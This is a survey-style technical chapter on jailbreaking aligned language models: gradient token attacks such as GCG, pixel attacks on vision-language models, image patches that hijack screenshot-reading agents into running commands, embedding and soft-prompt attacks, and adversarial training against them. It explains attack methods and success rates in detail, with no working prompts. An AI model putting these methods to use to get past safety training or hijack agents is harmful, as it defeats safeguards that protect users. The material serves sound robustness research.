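A comparison within one family of models avoids some of these problems. Cakar and colleagues attacked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with a faster relative of GCG that optimises mixtures of tokens. By the phrase check, the attack succeeded on 58% of requests to the model with 1 billion parameters, 34% for the 4-billion model and none for the 12-billion model. It scored 100% on the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, but only because it had made the model incoherent. The phrase check usually overstates success, so the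 zero is more informative than the other figures. At this budget, the attack did not even stop the 12-billion model from refusing. Gemma 3's unusually large vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but all four sizes share it.

Better attacks recover some of the lost success rate. Besides the new shortlist, Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack uses a loss that also penalises refusals that come after the target opening. With up to 1,000 steps per request and a plain starting suffix, it succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 68% for the GCG variant they tested. Against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the rates were 67% and 53%. The larger model seems to have been harder to attack here as well, but it was still far from safe. Against Vicuna-13B, TAO-Attack succeeded on every request, in an average of 82 steps.

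Vicuna's developers built their 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's weights, but Meta's own version had extensive safety training and took about seven times as many steps to attack. Newer models have not always resisted attacks better than Llama-2. TAO-Attack succeeded on every request against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in an average of 21 steps, but took 305 against Llama-2-7B, which is about a year older and the same size. Attacks of this type also succeeded on 100% of requests against Alibaba's later Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and on 90% with it on. How a developer trains a model to refuse appears to matter at least as much as the model's size or age.

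## Attacking aligned language models through images

A few weeks before GCG appeared, the best available text attacks almost never got past a chatbot's safety training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was due more to weak attacks than to strong training. They tested the text attacks on problems known to have a solution, and the attacks mostly failed to find it. They then attacked similar models through images and succeeded every time.

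### Telling a robust model from a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues began with two text attacks. ARCA, from 2023, is a stronger descendant of HotFlip and of Wallace and colleagues' trigger search. GBDA, from 2021, runs gradient descent on a probability distribution over tokens. Each attack could add 30 tokens before or after an innocent question, and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could not change the marker that the chat software inserted before the reply. Earlier tests were easier because they let the attacker control the text right up to the model's output.

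The table gives success rates in percent for GPT-2, for a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe, and for Vicuna, which had some safety training.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Vicuna looks robust here, and even the few successes overstate how well the attacks worked, because the test only checked whether the reply contained the toxic phrase. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

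There are two possible reasons for such low rates. Either hardly any input of 30 tokens makes Vicuna misbehave, or such inputs exist and the attacks miss them. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, since the attack comes back empty-handed either way. Carlini and colleagues therefore built test cases in which they already knew that a successful input existed:

1. They took a phrase after which the model almost always produces the same token. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama".
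2. They put other text in front of the phrase and recorded the next token each time. They tried every possible sequence of a given length, or a million random ones if there were too many. An opening bracket before "Barack", for instance, can make a closing bracket the next token.
3. They picked a token that came up very rarely, with a probability of about one in a million, as the target.
4. They gave the attack the phrase and the target, and asked it to find text that worked. Any solution counted, including one that the brute-force search had not found.

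The attacks could change between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the case. When the attacks did badly, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens they could change.

| Tokens the attack could change | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

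ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions, and still missed most of them when given ten times the space. For comparison, if one random sequence in a million works, a million random guesses have about a 63% chance of finding one that does.

Brute force takes a lot of compute, so the researchers ran the test only on GPT-2, which has no safety training, and they used harmless target tokens. The result removes the evidence that Vicuna was robust, but proving that Vicuna was vulnerable still required a successful attack.

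### Changing pixels instead of words

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A typical one in 2023 joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turned the picture into a list of vectors, and a small connecting network converted these into vectors the same size as token embeddings. The language model then processed them along with the embeddings of the user's words. These image vectors are soft tokens, because they don't have to match any entry in the vocabulary.

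Every stage of this pipeline is differentiable. If x is the image, z the soft tokens and L the token-forcing loss on a harmful opening, the chain rule gives the gradient for the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_z L$$

The attacker can therefore use PGD just as on an image classifier. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and ran up to 500 steps, with almost no limit on how much each pixel could change. They then measured the total change as an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

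| Model | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a distance of 2.5 means that each value typically changes by about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but by these averages the attack on LLaVA needed a change only about three to five times smaller than the attacks on the others.

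MiniGPT-4 adds vision to the language model Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Vicuna had resisted ARCA in 92% of cases, but it produced the attacker's toxic phrase every time when the attack came through an image. Safety training had left the behaviour in the model and only made it hard to trigger with the text attacks of the time.

### One picture for many requests

Carlini and colleagues designed each image to produce a particular reply. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, wanted a single image that would make a model comply with harmful requests in general. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, then used PGD to find an image that maximised the probability of these sentences, without optimising for compliance with any instruction.

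They then gave MiniGPT-4 the image together with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each, and judged them by hand. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. The unlimited image attack started from noise. The others started from a photograph of a panda and could change each pixel value by at most a set number of levels out of 255.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | All 40 (estimate) |
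|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 40 |
| Image, up to 16 levels | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 67 |
| Image, up to 32 levels | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 78 |
| Image, up to 64 levels | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 79 |
| Image, unlimited | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 82 |
| 32 tokens of text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 46 |

The last column is calculated from the others, whose percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories. The jumps in the hostility to humanity column mean little because that category has only about three instructions.

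The image raised compliance with requests about disinformation and violent crime, though the 66 sentences had nothing to do with either. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising its input on a few examples. Here the examples led the model to behave as if it had no safety training. But MiniGPT-4 already complied about 40% of the time with an ordinary picture, so the attack had only weak safeguards to overcome. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had much more safety training. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the attack raised the share of toxic replies from 9.2% to 52.3%.

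The text attack in the last row used AutoPrompt's search on the same 66 sentences. It took about twelve times as much computation as the image attack and still ended with a higher loss than the image limited to 16 levels. Qi and colleagues cautioned that a better search over tokens might narrow the gap, and GCG soon beat AutoPrompt by a wide margin on Llama-2.

They also tried cleaning the images before giving them to the model, by adding noise and then using an image-generating model to restore a natural picture. This cut the share of toxic replies to the unlimited image from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as for an ordinary picture. But the attack was not designed to survive this cleaning, and the researchers warned that an adaptive attack might.

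### Pixels and tokens as search spaces

A 224-by-224-pixel image takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4. Qi and colleagues counted the possible inputs of that size. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images, with 256 levels for each of 150,528 values, but only 10¹²⁸ possible 32-word texts from a dictionary of 10,000 words. Even an attacker who may change each value by at most 16 levels can choose among roughly 10²²⁸⁰⁰⁰ images.

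A larger space is more likely to contain a successful input, but the attacker still needs a way to find one. The gradient is a better guide for images than for text because pixels can be changed in steps small enough for its estimate of the effect to stay accurate, while swapping a token is often too large a change. Each step on an image takes one forward and one backward pass and can change all 150,528 values at once, whereas a step of GCG replaces a single token and takes hundreds of runs of the model.

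An attacker limited to text can only give the model embeddings from its vocabulary, while one who can alter an image can produce soft tokens that lie between those embeddings. Some of the success of image attacks may therefore come from inputs that no text could imitate.

### When the picture becomes tokens

Newer designs offer a way to separate these advantages, because some models turn pictures into discrete tokens too. Meta's Chameleon was the only open family of this kind in 2024. Its image tokeniser computes 1,024 vectors from a picture and replaces each vector v with the nearest entry c in a fixed list, the codebook:

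$$q(v) = c_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert v - c_j\rVert$$

Suppose the codebook has only two entries, the numbers 0 and 1. The tokeniser turns both 0.80 and 0.79 into 1, so a small change to the picture from one to the other has no effect on the language model. The gradient through this step is zero, except at 0.5, where the output jumps and no gradient exists, so PGD has no direction in which to change the picture.

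In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got round the non-differentiable tokeniser with a "tokenizer shortcut", a small differentiable network that imitates it. They built two versions. The embedding shortcut maps each vector directly into the language model's embedding space and can output any point in that space. The one-hot shortcut predicts a probability for each token and passes on the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

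The one-hot version at first predicted the correct token with almost complete confidence, which left hardly any gradient for the alternatives. The researchers fixed this by raising the temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 6 and 0, for example, the second token gets a probability of 0.2% at a temperature of 1, but 12% at a temperature of 3. Poor temperature settings reduced the success rate from 71% to as little as 13%.

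They tested images against the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, using 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The first column of figures shows results with the shortcut still in place when the model answers, which means the attacker is running an altered model. The second shows results with the real tokeniser.

| Attack | With the shortcut | With the real tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
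| None | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG suffix | Not applicable | 63.8% |

Rando and colleagues' conclusion that images outperform text attacks holds only for the altered model. On Chameleon as Meta released it, the text attack GCG did better than either kind of image. The images took less computation, an estimated 400,000 units per success against 1,060,000 for GCG, even though the attacker was optimising 1,024 image tokens and only 20 text tokens. They were also harder to filter out, because they lowered the prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the input is according to the model, whereas GCG's gibberish raised it.

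Discreteness therefore creates two obstacles, and the shortcut removes only one. It restores a gradient for the search, but the real tokeniser still can't pass on a vector that is not in its codebook, which probably explains why the embedding version's success dropped to zero. The one-hot version uses mixtures of real tokens, which stay closer to what the tokeniser can produce, and it kept about two thirds of its success. Discrete tokens made the attack on Chameleon harder and less reliable but did not stop it.

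### The conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues ended their paper by conjecturing that a better text attack might make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They thought so because image attacks had shown that some sequences of vectors cause harmful replies, and because existing text attacks had missed solutions that were known to exist.

The second reason is stronger than the first, because a harmful sequence of soft tokens need not have any text near it, just as the images computed with Rando and colleagues' embedding shortcut had no effective equivalent among Chameleon's tokens. But when an attack misses most known solutions, a better attack may well exist, and GCG soon succeeded against both Vicuna and Llama-2.

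It is less clear whether text now gives as much control as images. The pixel attacks of 2023 produced the chosen phrase on every attempt, while GCG produced an exact string on Llama-2 a little over half the time. However, GCG's target strings were much longer, and Llama-2 had more safety training than Vicuna. The comparison on Chameleon is fairer because it uses the same model and the same requests, and there GCG beat images that had to pass through the real tokeniser. On models with ordinary soft tokens, images still have an advantage because they can be optimised in smooth steps and with far less computation.

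### Image attacks on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023. Rashid and Dasu (2026) report in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* that newer ones, including the open models Qwen3-VL and Llama-4-Scout, resist older single-image jailbreaks. They attribute this resistance to safety training that covers known attack patterns.

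Such training doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to small changes in an image's pixels. *Mind the Spike* (2026) used very small pixel changes, some of only one level out of 255, to switch an unusually large internal activation on or off in open models of the Qwen and InternVL3.5 families. This worked on at least 90% of attempts in seven models and on 66 of 101 in the eighth. Switching an activation falls far short of obtaining a harmful reply. In *PA-Attack* (2026), changes of up to 8 levels lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about real-world photographs from 73.3% to 57.0%, but the attacker did not choose which wrong answers the model gave.

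Attacks that aim at a particular output have had very uneven results. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the success rate rose above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B with larger changes to the image, but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision however large the changes were.

Ordinary image processing can also disrupt an attack. A method in *Seeing No Evil* (2026) achieved a 92% jailbreak rate on Qwen-VL, compared with 61% for an earlier attack. Both rates were low after JPEG compression or blurring, and resizing or cropping also weakened both attacks noticeably. Many websites compress and resize uploaded images, so an attack that works with the original file may fail after the image is uploaded.

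### Agents that read screenshots

Pixel attacks matter more once a model can act. A computer-use agent takes screenshots, uses a vision-language model to choose its next action, and then clicks or types. The attacker is a third party who places a picture where the agent will see it, which makes the attack a prompt injection without readable instructions. The picture must still work when it fills only part of the screen, and after the agent has resized the screenshot and drawn numbered boxes on it.

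Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested image attacks on a Windows agent that used Llama 3.2 Vision. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post, to make the model write a malicious program of 33 or 52 tokens. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the whole program exactly. Patches computed for one user request on one screen always worked for that combination and often worked with other requests on the same screen, but they never worked on a different screen.

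They then computed patches on 12 requests and 12 screens together. These patches succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on requests and screens that the search had not used. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the website, the patches succeeded 38% to 67% of the time on new screens. But in every layout, desktop icons left the patch uncovered and the malicious post came first in the feed.

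An exact match shows only that the model wrote the attacker's text. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks had effects, such as a copied private key or a stopped service, inside isolated virtual machines. They computed a separate patch for each of five open models and ran 120 cases on each. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to write the attacker's command, turn it into a valid action, and carry it out.

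| Model | Wrote the target text | Valid action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

A tester who looked only at the text would have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable of the five, although no attack on it had any effect. Some attacks failed only because the agent clicked in the wrong place or lost track of the task, so they might succeed against better agents. The set-up also helped the attacker, because every innocent task already required the agent to open a terminal.

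Liu and colleagues computed each patch for a fixed position on the page. In one test, a patch produced its target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions.

An attacker can prepare for an image appearing at different positions on a page. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a single picture on a page, such as a product photograph, so that a web agent would choose that product. While searching for the right alteration, they moved the picture around the page and changed the items next to it. They also traced how the agent's software processes a reply and optimised only the tokens that determine the click, about an eighth of the original target.

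The agent clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier method. This average comes from page layouts the search had used. On new layouts, the rates ranged from 61% to 95% depending on the model and type of website. With one of the agents, 86.9% of full runs ended in the purchase, booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted. The researchers swapped the images inside their own browser, so they did not test whether the images would survive a website's upload process.

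Making a model click one of several items is easier than making it produce a whole terminal command, and the models were mostly older ones, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. With the same agent, Phi-3-Vision chose the attacker's item in 92.3% of cases, whereas attacks on its successor in *Breaking the weakest link* succeeded only about 2% of the time. The goals and model versions differ, but the contrast suggests that a model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist others.

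All three attacks on agents relied on the weights of the agent's model. Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, but it failed on a fourth that they had left out of the search. An attacker who knows the model may be hard to stop. Han and colleagues found that three existing defences for agents had little effect on their attack, and that defences designed against it helped only when they also made the agent much worse at its ordinary tasks.

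## Continuous attacks on text models and training against them

Images were easier to attack than text in large part because an attacker can change a pixel's value slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. One way around this is to give the model vectors that fall between the embeddings of real tokens during the search, so that ordinary gradient descent works on text too. The attacker must then convert the result back into tokens or find a way to use it directly.

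Continuous attacks take far less computation than GCG. This makes them attractive for adversarial training, which requires a steady supply of new attacks while the model trains.

### Sampling from a distribution over tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, searched for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Their attack, GBDA, keeps a table of scores Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts each row into the probability of each token at that position. The search adjusts the scores until texts drawn at random from these probabilities tend to fool the model.

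A random draw has no gradient, so GBDA replaces it with the Gumbel-softmax trick. For each token j at a position, the program adds a random number gⱼ to the score, divides by a temperature T and applies the softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_j+g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_v+g_v)/T\big)}, \qquad e = \sum_j \tilde\pi_j\, e_j$$

The model reads e, a mixture of token embeddings with these weights, and the gradient passes through it to the scores.

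Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the random numbers are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, the noisy scores are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 35% of the first token, 58% of the second and 7% of the third. At a temperature of 0.1, it is 99% of the second token. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution so that each token's chance of getting the highest noisy score equals its probability. A low temperature therefore imitates real sampling closely, but it leaves little gradient for the other tokens, which is the same problem Rando and colleagues had with their image tokeniser.

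Guo and colleagues attacked three language models that they had adapted to classify text. GBDA reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used text model from Google, at sorting news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%. Accuracy also fell below 10% in almost every other test. Because every part of the calculation is differentiable, Guo and colleagues could add penalties for clumsy language and for straying from the original meaning.

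The search lowers the average loss over mixtures, so a particular text drawn from the finished distribution may still fail. Guo and colleagues drew texts until one fooled the classifier or they reached a limit. This worked well against classifiers, where the attack only has to cause a wrong label. GBDA did badly on chatbots and hardly ever affected Vicuna in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

### Mixtures that turn back into single tokens

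Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, dropped the random noise and applied PGD to the weights of the mixture themselves. At each position, the weights must be at least zero and add up to 1. With three tokens, the allowed mixtures form a triangle whose corners are the real tokens. One step on the whole table of weights X is:

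$$X \leftarrow \Pi_{\text{entropy}}\Big(\Pi_{\text{simplex}}\big(X - \alpha\nabla_X L\big)\Big)$$

The inner projection returns the weights to the nearest allowed mixture. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights total 1. Suppose a gradient step moves the weights of three tokens from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4, 0), which total 1.3. Subtracting 0.15 from each and setting the negative result to zero gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). The third token has dropped out, and over many steps this leaves only a few candidates at each position.

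The outer projection limits how mixed the weights may be, as measured by the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. A single token has an index of 0, and two equally weighted tokens have an index of 0.5. The mixture (0.75, 0.25, 0) has an index of 0.375. If the limit were 0.18, the projection would move the weights to (0.9, 0.1, 0), which is closer to a real token.

After each step, the program picks the token with the largest weight at every position and runs the model on the resulting text. It keeps the best text found so far, so a mixture of tokens counts as progress only if the text taken from it beats the previous best. In one example, the projections narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. Even so, many steps sometimes passed before the search found a better text.

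| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Success after 60 seconds per request | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on mixtures | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

Success here means only that the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. PGD's four-point lead over GCG is too small to matter, because there were only 100 requests and Geisler and colleagues had tuned PGD on 50 of them. Its lead over GBDA is much larger, although the two methods run at almost the same speed. In their experiments, PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the computing time. They measured this by attacking 25 requests in parallel and dividing the time among them, so the result is more relevant to a developer with a long list of requests than to an attacker with one.

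The projection that limits mixing seems to matter less than the switch from noisy samples to direct weights. Removing both the projection and a feature that lets the search change the suffix's length raised the average loss only from 0.078 to 0.092, with a standard error of about 0.01 on each figure. A successor, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), also generates the model's replies from the rounded text at each step.

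### The cost of rounding

An attacker can also use gradient descent to optimise a soft prompt, a sequence of free vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings. This optimisation is easy, but the attack often stops working when the attacker then replaces each vector with the nearest token. Cakar and colleagues call this the "projection gap".

This example reuses the two toy tokens from the first section, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), but the loss at a point (u, v) is now 10(u − 0.4)².

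| Point | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A, the start | (1, 0) | 3.6 |
| Optimised soft prompt | (0.4, 0) | 0 |
| Nearest token to the soft prompt: A | (1, 0) | 3.6 |
| Token B | (0, 1) | 1.6 |

Gradient descent reaches a loss of zero, but rounding the soft prompt to the nearest token gives A again. Token B would have been better, but it is farther from the soft prompt than A. Rounding after every step doesn't help either, because each step starts from A again.

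Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed a compromise called PEZ. It keeps a continuous prompt P but computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, then applies that gradient to P:

$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}(P)\big)$$

Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, and γ is the step size. In the example, the gradient at A is (12, 0). With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes P to (0.4, 0), which still rounds to A. The program therefore uses the gradient at A again, and the second step takes P to (−0.2, 0), which is closer to B. If the program had replaced P with the nearest token after each step, it would have stayed at A. The next step would lead back to A, so it helps to store the best tokens found along the way.

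Wen and colleagues took this idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. They used PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators. For a picture of a campfire under the Milky Way, for example, it found an eight-token prompt that included "milkyway" and "campfire".

Against chatbots with safety training, PEZ did no better than GBDA. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, they were the two older methods that never got a model to output the exact target string. One likely reason is that PEZ uses the gradient at one token to jump to another, which may be too far away for the gradient to be accurate, whereas GCG tests hundreds of possible swaps on the model before choosing one.

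### Attacks that stay as vectors

An attacker who controls the software that runs the model doesn't need to round at all. In Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), *Soft Prompt Threats*, the attack adds between one and twenty free vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request and improves them all at once:

$$e_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow e_{\text{adv}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\nabla L\big(F(e\,\Vert\, e_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

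Here e is the embedded request, ‖ joins the two sequences, F is the model and y is an agreeable opening to the reply, as in GCG. The vectors can take any value in the embedding space. When each request was attacked separately, the models began to comply after nine steps on average. Schwinn and colleagues estimate that this is about 10,000 times faster than comparable searches over tokens.

They reported success rates of 99.4% to 100% on Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, all with about 7 billion parameters. They counted a request as broken if any reply generated during the search passed the refusal-phrase check. On Llama-2, the rate was as low as 68.5% when they counted only the first reply that began with the target opening.

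Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), from Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, adds no vectors. It moves the embeddings of the request itself and penalises large moves:

$$\min_E\; -\log p(y\mid E) + \lambda\,\lVert E - E_0\rVert^2$$

E₀ holds the original embeddings. Researchers had avoided this approach, presumably because changing the request's embeddings might destroy its meaning. Li and colleagues found that the changes were so small that every vector still rounded to its original token. Rounding therefore restored the original harmful request and removed everything that made the attack work.

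The PEO experiments used four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. A reply counted as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it so. BEAST, one of the methods in the comparison, builds a text suffix by beam search without computing gradients.

| Attack | AdvBench, range over four models | HarmBench, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
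| PEO | 72–79% | 38–50% |
| Soft prompts (Schwinn and colleagues) | 18–49% | 17–39% |
| GCG | 8–38% | 7–26% |
| BEAST | 5–25% | 8–44% |

PEO had the highest rate for every model on both benchmarks, but it could attack a request up to four times with different target openings, while the other methods got one run. On AdvBench, PEO's first attempt got past the refusal-phrase check less often than soft prompts did on three of the four models. On Llama-2, PEO got past it on 22% of requests after one attempt and 60% after four, compared with 41% for soft prompts. Li and colleagues didn't report the stricter judges' verdicts after each attempt, so it is unclear how much of PEO's lead comes from changing the request's own embeddings.

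### Who can use a continuous attack

| Method | What the search changes | What the model reads during the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Scores that set token probabilities | Noisy mixtures of tokens | Text |
| PGD on mixtures | Weights of the mixture | Mixtures, plus real text to check progress | Text |
| PEZ | Free vectors | The nearest real tokens | Text |
| Soft prompts and PEO | Free vectors | Those vectors | Vectors |

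All these searches need the model's weights. If the result is text, anyone can paste it into a chat window, though it may not work on the model behind it. Users can't submit a soft prompt to a commercial service, because the service converts text into embeddings on its own servers and doesn't accept vectors. A soft prompt made for one model also doesn't work on another, because the two models' embeddings differ in size and meaning.

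Li and colleagues warn that defences based on detecting strange suffixes could miss PEO, since it leaves the visible prompt unchanged. This matters less than it might seem, because anyone who can change the embeddings is running the model and can leave out any filter on the prompt.

Embedding attacks are therefore mainly a concern for open-weight models. Users of these models can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-2. For the embedding attack, they optimised the vectors on 25% of a set of harmful requests. For the other, they fine-tuned the model on Anthropic's red-teaming data. They tested both on the remaining 75% of the requests. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps. A single set of vectors shared by all requests reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory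 and no examples of harmful replies. Embedding attacks thus take less effort than fine-tuning but don't give the attacker a fundamentally new ability.

The same attacks are a sensible way for developers to test whether a model has forgotten what it was trained to forget. For example, researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama-2 to forget Harry Potter. It answered 3.6% of Schwinn and colleagues' 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for ordinary Llama-2. Embedding attacks raised the rate to 30.9%, which suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge. However, this rate counts a question as correct if any of many attempts was right, while ordinary Llama-2 had only one try. Sampling 100 answers per question without an attack gave 27.8%, so in this case, asking repeatedly revealed nearly as much as the attack.

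### Adversarial training with GCG

The min-max formula for adversarial training applies to text as well as images, but the inner maximum is expensive when each attack is a search over tokens. R2D2, which the developers of the HarmBench benchmark released in 2024, was the first method of this kind that made a chatbot substantially more robust. It runs GCG during training and adjusts the weights to minimise a sum of three terms:

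$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the attack, y is a refusal and ŷ is the harmful reply the attack is meant to produce. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, in which y_u is a good answer to x_u. Without this term, the model can learn to refuse everything.

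R2D2 saves some computation by updating its attacks only every few training steps. It is still slow because creating a GCG attack from scratch takes thousands of model runs, and the attack becomes outdated as the weights change.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced GCG with a ten-step embedding attack. The attack can move each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. This gives it a clear limit, much like the ε for pixels, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' attack has none.

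"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" tests two training methods. CAT (continuous adversarial training) keeps R2D2's three loss terms and adds a cut-off to the first two. Without the cut-off, the model could keep lowering its loss by making the harmful reply less probable, long after that probability had become negligible.

CAPO, the other method, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under training, p_θ, with a frozen copy of the original, p₀:

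$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The quantity h measures how much more the new model favours the refusal under attack than the original did without an attack. The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), which is 2 if β is 0.25. Past that point, a stronger preference for refusing increases the loss, which limits how far the model moves from the original.

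The table compares the compute needed for training, based on Xhonneux and colleagues' timings on one data-centre GPU. The last row is the time per update multiplied by the number of updates.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,565 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Time per update | 26 minutes | 3.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
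| Total at that speed | 36 days | 42 minutes | 19 minutes |

A single attack takes about 128 times fewer passes than in R2D2, and CAPO's whole training run takes about 299 times fewer. The rest of the saving comes from training on fewer examples. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, also attributes the low compute to the fact that PGD finds a strong change to the embeddings quickly, while finding a strong jailbreak prompt takes a long search.

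Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters against attacks on their embeddings, then tested them with GCG and two other attacks that produce text. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a jailbreak repeatedly in response to the target's replies. The training made every chatbot more robust on average, although it had included none of these three attacks. When the researchers ran CAPO on Google's Gemma without any attacks, robustness didn't improve, so fine-tuning on refusals alone doesn't explain the result.

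The gains varied with the model and the attack. After CAPO, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks on every request, but after CAT, PAIR still often succeeded against both Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. PAIR succeeded on 4 of 40 requests (10%) against Zephyr-7B after CAT, and on 16 (40%) against the R2D2 version of Zephyr. Xhonneux and colleagues used only these 40 requests, and even no successes in 40 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

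### Models that refuse too much

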